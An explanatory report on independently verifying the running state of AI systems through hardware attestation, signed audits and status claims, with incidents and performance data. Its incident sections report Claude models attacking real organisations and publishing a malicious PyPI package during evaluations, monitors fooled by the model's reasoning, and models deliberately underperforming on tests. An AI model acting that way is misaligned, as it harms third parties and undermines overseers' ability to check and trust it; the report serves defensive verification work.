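# Independent, real-time verification of AI system status: how it works, who should do it, and how the result can be shown

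## What the status of an AI system is, and why the provider's word may not be enough

The status of an AI system is the set of facts about it while it runs: which model is answering, whether its settings are the approved ones, whether its safeguards are on, what testing it has been through and whether it is working normally. Verification is independent when someone other than the company running the system checks these facts, and real-time when they do so while people are using the system.

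Independent verification is needed because of how people access large AI models. A model sits on the servers of a provider, the organisation that runs it. An operator, such as a hospital or a software firm that builds the model into its own work, sends text to the provider over the internet and gets text back. The reply usually includes a model name, which the provider's own software adds.

A status claim is a checkable statement about a running AI system, for example that a certain version produced an answer. *Verifiable Claim for AI System Artifacts*, a design guide from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, uses the related term "verifiable claim" for a statement about an AI system, or part of one, that a verification mechanism substantiates. A provider's announcement makes a statement but doesn't include a mechanism to verify it.

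### Two failures that outsiders could not diagnose

In August and September 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, served degraded answers for weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes this to three bugs in the serving software. From 5 August, one bug sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of that model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change in load balancing sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were affected. Routing was "sticky", so users whose requests went to a wrong server tended to have later requests sent there too, while other users noticed nothing. Deployments on 25 and 26 August added two more bugs. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could discard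 the most probable next word.

Users complained, but at first Anthropic could not tell their complaints from ordinary feedback. Its own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. An operator outside the company was in an even worse position, unable to tell whether the cause was a bug, bad luck, or a deliberate cut in quality to save money. Anthropic denied ever making such cuts. The denial may well be true, but customers had no way to check it.

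In the 2026 case, Anthropic was testing its models with cybersecurity exercises in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during these exercises. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it.

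Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner firm whose test environment it was using, knew that the connection was open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the earliest of the three incidents it initially found was from April. The company identified them on 24 July, and only because a similar disclosure by OpenAI had prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. The two victims it managed to reach had noticed nothing. The review missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January, came to light in August.

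Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it said the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and conceded that it should not have based such strong claims on the models' own statements.

In both cases the provider seems to have been honest but mistaken. A provider could also be dishonest, and *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes some companies that serve openly published models but deliver something measurably different from the original. An outside check has to work whether the provider's claim is wrong by mistake or dishonestly.

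### What there is to check

A language model consists largely of weights, billions of numbers that training has fixed. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If ℓᵢ is the logit of token i, the serving software turns the scores into probabilities by the formula

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T)

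where T is a setting called temperature. A low T concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens. The software then samples, meaning that it draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

Suppose there are only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, and T is 1. Their probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. One way to sample is to pick a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.665 gives the first token, one between 0.665 and 0.910 gives the second, and anything higher gives the third. Computers produce such numbers from a starting value called the seed, and the same seed always yields the same numbers. A checker with the weights, settings and seed can therefore work out that the number was, say, 0.70 and that the second token should have appeared.

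Repetition is rarely exact, however. Computer arithmetic rounds, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of addition depends on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling. If rounding moves the first boundary from 0.665 to 0.664, a random number that falls between the two picks a different token, and the rest of the answer may diverge from there. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which running one input through one model 1,000 times produced 80 different outputs, even though the most probable token was always chosen and no random draw was involved. They say a verifier needs a full specification of the process: the model's architecture and weights, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and the seed.

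One of the 2025 bugs was in the sampling step. Anthropic's software discards the least likely tokens before it picks one at random, and a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens sometimes missed the top one. In the three-token example, the first token would be dropped and the second would be picked about 73% of the time, even though the model's weights had not changed.

Two cryptographic tools let an outsider check files and messages. The first, a hash function, turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single weight gives a different one, and with a sound hash function nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. Engineers use the word "measurement" for the hash of the code, configuration or weights that a machine has loaded. The second tool, a digital signature, uses a pair of keys.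 The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the owner signed it and that nobody has altered it since.

Both tools have narrow uses. A provider can sign a false statement, and a correct hash for a file on disk does not prove that the server is using that file. A hash of the weights would not have exposed the 2025 fault either. The software developer Simon Willison, writing about one of Anthropic's notices at the time, pointed out that the company does not change a released model's weights without changing its version number. Nothing in Anthropic's later account suggests that it broke that rule, so the hash would have matched throughout the fault.

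### Five kinds of status claim

It helps to sort status claims by the fact they assert, because evidence for one kind can be worthless for another.

| Kind | Example of a claim | Evidence that could bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Version 2 of model X produced this answer | A signed measurement of the loaded weights; a rerun on a trusted copy; statistical comparison of many answers |
| Integrity | The weights, settings and system prompt are the approved ones | Measurements of the configuration and prompt as well as the weights; a record of changes |
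| Safeguards | A filter for cyberattack requests is checking this traffic | A measurement of the filter's code; proof that requests pass through it; trial requests that it should block |
| Assessment | Laboratory Y tested version 2 in October | A signed report that gives the tester, date, exact version and level of access |
| Operating state | The service is running normally | Error counts; regular test requests from outside; logs of suspensions and human interventions |

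Identity is the simplest part of an AI system's status to state, but the usual documents do little to establish it. Developers publish model cards, which describe a model's training data, intended use and test results. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, call the card "a disclosure, not a verifiable credential", since nothing in it links the model running on the server to the model it describes. The digital certificates that servers present to one another authenticate the running process or account, but don't establish which weights and instructions it uses.

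Integrity covers everything around the weights that shapes the answers, including the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its programming tool Claude Code in the spring of 2026 that show how much this can matter. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from idle sessions, but a bug cleared it again on every turn, which made the model seem forgetful. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of replies, and a later test found that this line lowered performance on one evaluation by 3%. Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were not affected. Internal use and testing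 did not at first reproduce the faults. Two of the three changes were intentional, so an altered system need not be a broken one, but an operator would still want to know about the change.

Safeguards are often separate programs, so identifying the model does not show whether they are running. In the 2026 security tests, the filters that ship with Claude were deliberately turned off, as is standard when measuring what a model can do. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that the institute also deliberately tests models with open internet access and some filters disabled. An open connection is therefore a fault only if it departs from the declared configuration, so a verifier needs to know that configuration as well as the system's actual state. A monitor can also be running and still miss an attack. When Anthropic ran a new set of monitors over the transcripts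 of the first three incidents, the monitors missed the PyPI attack because the model's written reasoning described the environment as simulated and they treated that description as accurate.

An assessment claim is about the past, and its value depends on details that a badge or headline would omit. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives those details at the top. The three reviewers work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They based their review solely on Anthropic's internal risk report of August 2026 and call the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text. A label reading "Independently reviewed, October 2026" would also be true, but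 it would be much less useful to a reader deciding how much weight to give the review.

Operating state is the only kind of status that is already commonly displayed in public. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), an entry on the company's status page, listed "degraded performance" for one model and named three affected components. According to the same page, its availability figures combine all customer tiers, models and error types, so an individual operator cannot tell from them how available its own service is.

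Such pages are also slow to show a fault in quality. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), posted on 9 September after another incident notice the week before, described the Sonnet 4 fault as resolved and dated it from 5 August to 4 September. The later postmortem also dates the fix to 4 September, but it gives 16 September as the end of the rollout to Anthropic's own platforms and Google's cloud, with the rollout to Amazon's still unfinished.

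### Who takes part in a check

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, names the parties to this kind of check. It describes an architecture for remote attestation, in which one machine gives another believable evidence about its own state. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, published the document for information rather than as a binding standard.

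The attester is the machine whose state is being checked. It produces evidence, typically signed measurements of what it has loaded. A reference value provider supplies reference values, the measurements expected from an approved system. An endorser, usually the hardware's manufacturer, vouches that the machine can measure and sign reliably. The verifier compares the evidence with the reference values and issues a result, and the relying party acts on it.

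For example, a hospital might send patient notes to a hosted model. The provider's server is the attester, and the chip maker is its endorser. The model's developer publishes the hash of the released weights as a reference value, an auditing firm acts as verifier, and the hospital's software, as relying party, withholds the notes if the result is bad. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the machine, from trust, a choice someone makes about it. Here the hospital makes that choice, and a games company could reasonably make a different one on the same result.

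The architecture allows one organisation to hold several roles. With an ordinary status page, the provider holds nearly all of them: it runs the machines, decides what counts as normal, does the checking and announces the result. If an outside verifier takes over the checking but the provider still supplies the reference values, the verifier can confirm only that the server runs what the provider says it should run.

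### Judging a model and proving that it is the one running

Judging whether a model is acceptable requires testing it and weighing the results, while proving that the same model is now answering requests requires evidence from the running system. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, separates these two tasks for a public agency that uses a language model to help score research proposals. The agency wants to keep the model and its scoring guide secret so that applicants cannot tailor their proposals to them. Applicants who appeal want to know that the agency used the declared model and guide on the proposal they submitted. Remote attestation, in which the hardware produces a signed record, can meet both needs, but Bicakci cautions that it "does not certify that the model made a good decision."

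Suppose outside examiners test the agency's model in March and find its scores fair. In May the agency switches to a cheaper model and keeps the old name. The examiners' report is still accurate, but it describes a model the agency no longer uses. Now suppose instead that the agency never switches models and its signed record for every proposal passes verification, but nobody has examined the model, which marks down applicants from little-known institutions. An applicant who takes "verified" to mean "fair" would be misled. Such bias is realistic, since Bicakci cites research in which language models' scores varied with a proposal's framing, length and institutional signals.

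The 2025 serving fault fits the same pattern. If Anthropic's servers had produced a signed measurement of their serving software, it would have matched the version Anthropic had approved for release, which contained the bugs.

The judgement and the proof support each other only if they refer to the same system. The examiners have to record the exact measurements of the weights, settings and prompt they tested, and the running system has to report matching measurements. A matching model name is not enough. Exact matches are hard to maintain because providers change their systems all the time. Claude Code went through its three changes in about six weeks, and a single new line in a system prompt breaks the match. Someone then has to decide whether a judgement made in March still holds for the system running in May, because a hash cannot show that.

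## Hardware attestation: a signed report of what is running

A test report from March is useful in May only if the running server can show its measurements in a way outsiders can believe. Ordinary software can't do this, because whoever controls the server can make it send back any hash they like. Some processors can run a program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that the machine's owner cannot read or alter, even with full control of the operating system. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the platform hashes the exact software it loads into the TEE and signs a document, called an attestation, that contains the hash.

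Cloud servers usually protect a whole virtual machine in this way. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and one physical server can host many of them. Intel's technology for this is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Both are meant to stop the cloud provider from looking inside the virtual machine or changing what it does, though the provider can still switch it off or cut its network connection.

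### One attestation from start to finish

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build an attested language-model service. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the kernel (the core of the operating system), the kernel's settings and a small set of startup files, a process called measured boot. These hashes don't cover the disk that holds the rest of the software, so Cai and colleagues add a disk-checking program to the startup files. If a provider removed that program, the hash of the startup files would change.

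Systems that load software in layers usually keep a running record, R. If H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings, each layer updates the record like this:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(layer))

Software that loads later can add to the record but can't erase earlier entries. Changing a layer or the order of the layers changes the final value.

The processor doesn't distinguish model weights from other data, so the inference server, the program that runs the model, has to hash the weight file. In one design in *Attestable Audit* (2026), the server is open source and the weights are secret. The server adds the hash of the weights to the evidence. A verifier can trust this hash because the boot measurements identify the server, and anyone can read the server's code to check that it hashes the weights correctly.

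The relying party, such as a hospital's software, sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The processor puts the nonce and the measurements into a report and signs it with a private key. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the key in its graphics chips is fused into the silicon at the factory and never exposed to software. The chip maker's certificates let outsiders confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

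Bicakci lists three checks on the report. The signature must be valid under the chip maker's certificate chain, the measurements must match reference values the relying party trusts, and the nonce must be fresh.

### Three runs of the same check

Suppose the hospital accepts only software with the measurement b7e2 and weights with the hash 41c9. These values are invented and much shorter than real ones. A hash from SHA-256, a common hash function, has 64 hexadecimal characters.

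| | Honest run | Altered weights | Replayed report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce the hospital sent | 7350 | 2918 | 6604 |
| Nonce in the report | 7350 | 2918 | **7350** |
| Software (should be b7e2) | b7e2 | b7e2 | b7e2 |
| Weights (should be 41c9) | 41c9 | **d83f** | 41c9 |
| Signature | valid | valid | valid |
| Result | accept | reject: wrong weights | reject: old nonce |

In the second run, the provider has loaded a compressed copy of the model to save money. It can't change d83f to 41c9 in the report, because any edit breaks the signature. It also can't rewrite the server to always report 41c9, because the rewritten server's measurement would no longer be b7e2.

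In the third run the provider has again changed the weights, but it sends a saved copy of the report from the first run. Every hash in that report is correct and the chip did sign it, so the verifier can tell that the report is old only because it contains the first run's nonce.

A provider could still pass all three checks by running the approved setup on one machine and using it only to produce reports. It would forward each nonce to that machine, return the genuine report to the hospital, and answer the hospital's questions from a cheaper machine. To prevent this, the software inside the TEE generates a key pair for the encrypted connection and puts the public key, or a hash of it, in the report beside the nonce. The private key stays inside the TEE. If the report contains the key hash e05a but the hospital's connection uses a key that hashes to 9b17, the report describes a different machine,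 and the hospital rejects it.

Engineers call this channel binding. In Xie and colleagues' version, the customer's software sends the text of the request only after the check passes, so a machine that fails the check never receives it.

### Measuring a very large file

A large model's weights can take up a terabyte, and *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) warns that hashing a large file in the simplest way can delay deployment. It recommends a Merkle tree. To build one, software splits the file into pieces, hashes each piece, then hashes those hashes in pairs, repeating until one hash remains. Many processors can share the work, and a change to any piece changes the final hash. With 1,024 pieces, a verifier can check one piece against the final hash using only that piece and ten other hashes, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

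Rehashing the weights for every question would waste computation, so the system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes them once at startup and reuses the result in every later attestation. The hash describes the weights as they were when loaded, and it stays accurate only as long as the TEE prevents later changes. The hash also covers an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the main model and can change its answers. A hash of the main weights alone would not detect a change to the adapter.

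### Graphics processors and groups of machines

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which a TEE on the main processor doesn't automatically protect. NVIDIA's recent GPUs have a confidential mode for this purpose. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how it works. The GPU starts in a protected state, its link to the main processor is encrypted, and it releases the session keys only after attestation succeeds.

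The relying party now needs evidence about two chips. Intel's documentation describes two independent verifiers, Intel's service for the main processor and NVIDIA's for the GPU. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* defines results including whether the nonce matched and whether the GPU's measurements matched the reference values. Those values describe the GPU's driver and firmware, the low-level software that operates the chip. The hash of the model's weights still has to come from the inference server.

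NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* uses attestation to control access to a model's weights as well as to report what is running. The model's developer encrypts the weights, and a key service releases the decryption key only to a virtual machine that passes the check. This suits a developer who wants to install a secret model in a customer's building. It does much less to restrain a provider that runs its own model, because the provider also has the key.

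When a model is too big for one GPU, the connections between GPUs also need protection. In NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, confidential mode leaves these connections unencrypted and isolates the GPUs as a group instead. The newer Blackwell chips encrypt the connections, and NVIDIA supports groups of up to eight GPUs.

Attestation gets harder when a system spans more than one server. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires every component with access to readable weights, prompts or responses to be inside the attested boundary. A customer's connection ends at one machine, so the software on that machine has to verify any other machine before passing text to it. Asad and Grunseid write that confidential mode currently blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network card, so data bound for another server has to go through the main processor and its slower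 encrypted path. They expect a new hardware standard to allow direct transfers, but their test system did not support that standard.

A large service also runs many servers for the same job, and an attestation from one is not evidence about the others. In 2025, for example, a routing fault at Anthropic sent some requests to servers configured for longer inputs. Both configurations would presumably have been on Anthropic's approved list, so a customer who accepted anything on the list would not have noticed the fault. A customer who insisted on the standard configuration could have seen a mismatch, but only if the measurement covered the configuration and the check reached the server handling the request.

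### What attested inference costs

Published measurements of how much confidential mode slows inference (running a trained model to produce answers) range from almost nothing to more than doubling the delay, so the setup of each test matters.

Besides the tests by Asad and Grunseid and by NVIDIA, the cloud firm Phala has published results for Blackwell in *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), and the hosting firm Tinfoil has done so in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026). Results for the older H100 appear in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), from Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym, and *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025), from ETH Zurich. In the table, throughput is the number of tokens a system produces per second.

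| Test | Hardware | Model and software | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned | Four or eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang | Throughput down about 1.5% on four GPUs, 3% on eight |
| Asad and Grunseid, untuned | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | Throughput down 34–39% |
| NVIDIA | HGX B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, patched SGLang | Throughput down 1.0–7.5% |
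| Yin and Wang | B300 and RTX Pro 6000 | vLLM | Throughput down 13–27% |
| Verma and Drean | B300 and H200 | Several models, including Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2.6; three serving programs | Delay between tokens up from about 1% to over 100% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | Throughput down 15.0% and 17.5%; delay before the first token up 21.8% and 27.8% |
| Chrapek and Copik | H100 | Language-model inference | Throughput down 4–8% |

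Wang and colleagues report throughput drops of 17.7% and 21.1% in their abstract. The table shows smaller drops because they divided the gap by the slower, confidential speed, while the table always divides it by the normal speed. For Mistral-7B, throughput fell from 1,458.65 to 1,239.26 tokens per second, a drop of 15.0% from the normal speed. NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, but in its own results throughput fell to 92.5% of normal at 128 simultaneous requests.

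Most of the spread comes from software. SGLang and vLLM are programs that serve models to many users at once, and neither originally expected an encrypted link between the main processor and the GPU. The GPU's arithmetic is hardly affected: Yin and Wang measured it at 99.8% of normal speed on a B300. Communication is the problem. Asad and Grunseid found that each command to a single GPU took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. With vLLM and eight simultaneous requests, the main processor sent about 185 commands for every step of text generation, which predicts a delay of

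185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds.

In one measurement, the overhead added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.51 milliseconds, which reduced throughput by a third. Recording the commands once and replaying them as a group removes most of this delay. In a synthetic test, it reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

The 34–39% loss in the table arose instead because, in confidential mode, the scheduler stopped to wait for the data that the GPU sends to the main processor after every token. A patch that moves the waiting to a separate worker reduced the loss to under 1% in most tests of another model on one B200. Some loss remains when several GPUs share a model, because they constantly exchange encrypted data. The loss also depends on the workload. In the eight-GPU test, it was about 14% for answers of 256 tokens and about 1% for answers of 2,048.

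Most of these testers work for companies with an interest in confidential computing, although Phala and Tinfoil still published large performance losses. Verma and Drean generally ran each benchmark once per setting, so small differences in their results mean little. Wang and colleagues tested with Secure Boot, a protection for the startup process, switched off, and do not claim that their setup was fully secure. Asad and Grunseid did not measure attestation itself, startup time or transfers between servers. NVIDIA says that attestation typically happens once, at startup, and adds no delay to individual requests, but a hospital that wanted a fresh report for every conversation would need attestation more often.

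So the loss for a well-tuned service on a single server is a few percent, which is too small to be a convincing reason to refuse attestation. None of these tests measured the loss for a service that splits each request across several servers. NVIDIA promises performance "comparable to unencrypted models" for its newer Rubin generation in *Confidential AI Solutions*, but none of the tests in the table used Rubin chips.

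### Models on phones and other devices

The server approach doesn't work unchanged on phones. Most phones have Arm processors, whose usual TEE offers only 10 to 32 megabytes of protected memory, while a language model needs gigabytes. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model in ordinary memory and uses the TEE to spot-check it.

Before the device ships, its maker slightly adjusts the model's weights so that each layer, or stage of the model's calculation, carries a watermark. The watermark is a hidden pattern that appears in the layer's output when the layer receives certain secret inputs. While the model is running, a timer inside the TEE starts a check every 100 tokens. The TEE chooses a few layers at random, the system copies them into a protected memory area enlarged to 512 megabytes, and the TEE runs the secret inputs through them there. If any watermark is wrong,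 the device resets.

Random choice makes it risky to alter the model. If a model has n layers, an attacker has changed t of them, and each check covers k, the chance of escaping r checks is

P = [ C(n − t, k) / C(n, k) ]ʳ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k layers out of n. Zhang and colleagues work through the case of Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, with four altered and four checked at a time. The attacker escapes one check 61% of the time, but escapes ten checks, the number in a conversation of 1,000 tokens, only about 0.7% of the time. The same formula is less reassuring about small changes. An attacker who alters a single layer escapes ten checks about 31% of the time. AttestLLM has a second defence for such cases, a supervising program that watches the model's memory and blocks the model if anything changes there.

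Zhang and colleagues measured the overhead on an eight-core Arm processor with 16 gigabytes of memory running Android 13, using six models with between 1 and 15 billion parameters. The time to generate a token rose by 8.3% on average for models stored at 8-bit precision and 9.3% for those stored at 4-bit precision. Energy use rose by 7.0% and 7.3%, respectively. Running the whole model inside the TEE, piece by piece, would have increased the time per token by 626% and 473% at the two precisions.

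AttestLLM protects the device's maker, for example against a reseller who installs an unauthorised model. It assumes that the operating system is trustworthy, and the watermark keys are secret. A user who doubts the maker's claims would need some other check.

### What a matching hash leaves open

Xie and colleagues point out that attestation proves which code is running but not that the code is harmless, so a biased model or a program with a security hole can still pass every check.

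The reference value b7e2 is also of little use if only the provider knows what produced it. Outsiders need the source code and a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical program and therefore the same measurement. They can then read the code, compile it on their own computers and check that the measurement is b7e2. Public logs of approved measurements can help them agree on which value to expect.

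Reading the code is realistic when there isn't much of it. Xie and colleagues kept the trusted part of their system, a relay for requests to language models, to 851 lines. They planted ten faults in it and asked two ordinary AI coding agents to find them. One found eight and the other all ten. An operating system and an inference server together contain far more code, and a small pilot with planted faults doesn't show that anyone would find a subtle fault in them.

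Secret weights are another limit on what outsiders can check. Anyone can download an openly published model and compute its hash, but for a closed model they have to rely on the provider's hash. Cai and colleagues suggest treating the model's name as an alias for one fixed set of weights and checking that the name always comes with the same hash. This would expose a silent switch of weights in May.

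A measurement also covers only what the system's designers chose to include. If the server fetches its system prompt from a database after startup and nothing hashes it, the provider can rewrite the prompt without changing the attestation. The guarantee depends too on the relying party's own software performing the checks correctly, as Xie and colleagues point out.

### Trust in the chip maker

Attestation still requires trust in a company but, as Cai and colleagues say, it moves that trust from the provider's honesty to the hardware manufacturer's integrity.

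NVIDIA, for example, fills several of the roles that Birkholz and colleagues separate. It makes the GPU, vouches for the GPU's signing key, and signs and hosts the reference values. It lists as an advantage that customers don't need to keep their own reference values. The same service supplies reference values for NVIDIA's network cards and switches, according to a wiki of the IETF, the standards body that published Birkholz and colleagues' document. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes a central verification service run by the company, along with software that lets customers verify a GPU locally. Customers who verify locally don't depend on the company's verification service, but they still depend on its keys and reference values.

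Outsiders can't fully inspect the lowest layer. Verma and Drean, who run these chips professionally, could measure a fixed delay in communication between GPUs but couldn't find its exact cause, which lay in NVIDIA's closed firmware.

For detecting model substitution, trusting the chip maker instead of the provider is probably still a good exchange. A chip maker gains little by helping a provider pass off a cheap model as an expensive one, whereas the provider saves money on every request. The drawback is that a compromised root key or a serious firmware flaw could undermine attestations from many providers at once.

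### Physical access

Researchers with physical access to machines have defeated some of these protections. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that physical side channels can leak the contents of a TEE, and they do not claim that their system resists such attacks. Some industry descriptions are less cautious. Asad and Grunseid include "someone with physical access" among the parties that confidential computing is supposed to keep out, but their study tested only speed and assumed the security. NVIDIA says only that its signing key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host system, which does not cover attacks by someone who can open the case.

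How much this matters depends on who might cheat. A company that rents a server usually worries about a hacked operating system or a dishonest administrator working remotely, and TEEs were designed with those threats in mind. In independent verification, the provider is the one being checked, and it often owns the building that houses the servers. If it could extract a chip's signing key, it could sign false reports that pass every check in the hospital example.

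Attestation would still expose an accidental mix-up of models, an unapproved update or a change by an outside hacker, because none of these involves tampering with hardware. It also makes deliberate fraud harder, since the provider would need specialist skills and staff willing to keep quiet. The evidence is stronger if someone other than the provider controls and guards the building that houses the machines. If the provider controls the building and has a strong motive to deceive, a relying party also needs evidence that doesn't depend on the provider's chips.

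## Signing more than identity: test results, safeguards and the route of a request

An attestation has room for extra data, which the hospital's check used for a nonce and a key hash. The software inside a TEE can include other data there, such as a test score it has just computed, and the chip's signature then covers the score. A relying party that has matched the software's measurement to its source code knows how the software computed the score. Researchers call this "property attestation" because it supports claims about what a model has done or been through, as well as which model it is.

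### A benchmark score tied to one model

Suppose examiners want to test a model whose weights the provider won't share, using questions the examiners won't share because the provider could train the model to answer them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both sides send their material, encrypted, to a TEE that hides each side's material from the other. The design has three steps.

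1. **Preparation (optional).** The provider sends the full model to a TEE, which makes a quantized copy, meaning one that stores its numbers at lower precision. The TEE signs the hashes of both versions and publishes the signed record in a transparency log, a public, append-only record.
2. **Audit.** The provider uploads the model, and the examiners upload their test program and questions. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, a compartment that stops the model and the test program from interfering with the signing software. It publishes a single overall score, signed together with the hashes of the model, test program and questions.
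3. **Use.** A TEE that serves users fetches the signed records from the log, loads the model, and stops if the model's hash is not the one in the records. Each answer comes with a signature covering the model's hash, the score, the user's question and the answer.

If the model tested in March had the hash 41c9 and the provider tries to load a cheaper one with the hash d83f in May, the TEE will not serve it. A user who receives a harmful answer can also use the signatures to show a regulator that the answer came from a model with a good score.

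Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE, using Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared it with a 16-bit version on an ordinary GPU. The enclave version answered 51.4% of MMLU's multiple-choice questions correctly, and the GPU version 58.9%. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, the enclave version produced toxic replies in 2.4% of cases and the GPU version in 2.6%. On a summarisation task, the enclave version scored 0.47 for similarity to a reference text and the GPU version 0.58.

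These gaps matter because the preparation step would let a provider serve the full model based on an audit of the quantized copy. The signed record proves that the copy came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. Their MMLU scores differed by 7.5 percentage points here, although the enclave version also had less room for text. A cautious user would want a score for the exact version that is answering.

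The prototype was slow because Nitro Enclaves can't use a GPU. It generated 1.84 tokens per second, against 202 on the GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor with as many cores, and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave was therefore about 2.2 times as expensive as the ordinary processor and 48 times as expensive as the GPU. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the ordinary processor with the GPU.) Schnabl and colleagues expected a version using confidential GPUs to cost as little as five times the normal price, and the more recent GPU tests in the previous section suggest that even this estimate was too high.

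Better hardware won't improve the test itself, though. Schnabl and colleagues cite research showing that language models can deliberately underperform in evaluations. If a model hid a dangerous ability this way, the TEE would still sign the misleading score, and the signature would pass every check.

### Signed records of training and use

The same method works for other operations involving a model. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) applies it to training, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), evaluation and chat, using an Intel TDX virtual machine and an NVIDIA H100. For each operation, the TEE signs the operation's name, a challenge from the requester, and hashes of all its inputs and outputs.

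The table gives some of their timings. The normal times already include confidential mode, so the increases come only from the extra measurements. In the first three rows, the data stayed on disk.

| Operation | What the signature covers | Normal time | Time with signing | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | Training data, settings, model design, finished model | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.9% |
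| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | Original model, new data, settings, resulting model | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU | Model, questions, score | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 12.6% |
| One question to Llama-3.1-8B | Model, question, answer | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
| A simulated chat of 50 questions | Model, question, answer, earlier conversation | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 12.8% |

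Chantasantitam and colleagues report lower percentages because they divide the extra time by the longer total. The single question took three times as long almost entirely because of hashing. Hashing the 15-gigabyte model took 27.2 seconds, which was most of the hashing time. Producing the attestation took less than a second. A service that hashed its weights once at startup would avoid most of the delay.

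Training data needs a different kind of hash. A large dataset doesn't fit in protected memory, so it stays on an ordinary disk, where the machine's owner could change a record after the software had hashed the whole file. The TEE therefore hashes each record as it reads it. Training software reads records in random order, however, and the running record R used for startup software would come out differently for every order. Chantasantitam and colleagues multiply the hashes instead:

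M = h(r₁ ‖ 1) × h(r₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(rₙ ‖ n) mod q

Here rᵢ is the record at position i, h hashes it to a number, and q is a large prime. Suppose three records have the hashes 3, 5 and 7, and q is 11. Their product is 105 in any order, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 11. If the owner replaces the second record with one whose hash is 4, the product is 84 and the remainder is 7. Because each hash also covers the record's position, the owner can't supply record 12 when the software requests record 7.

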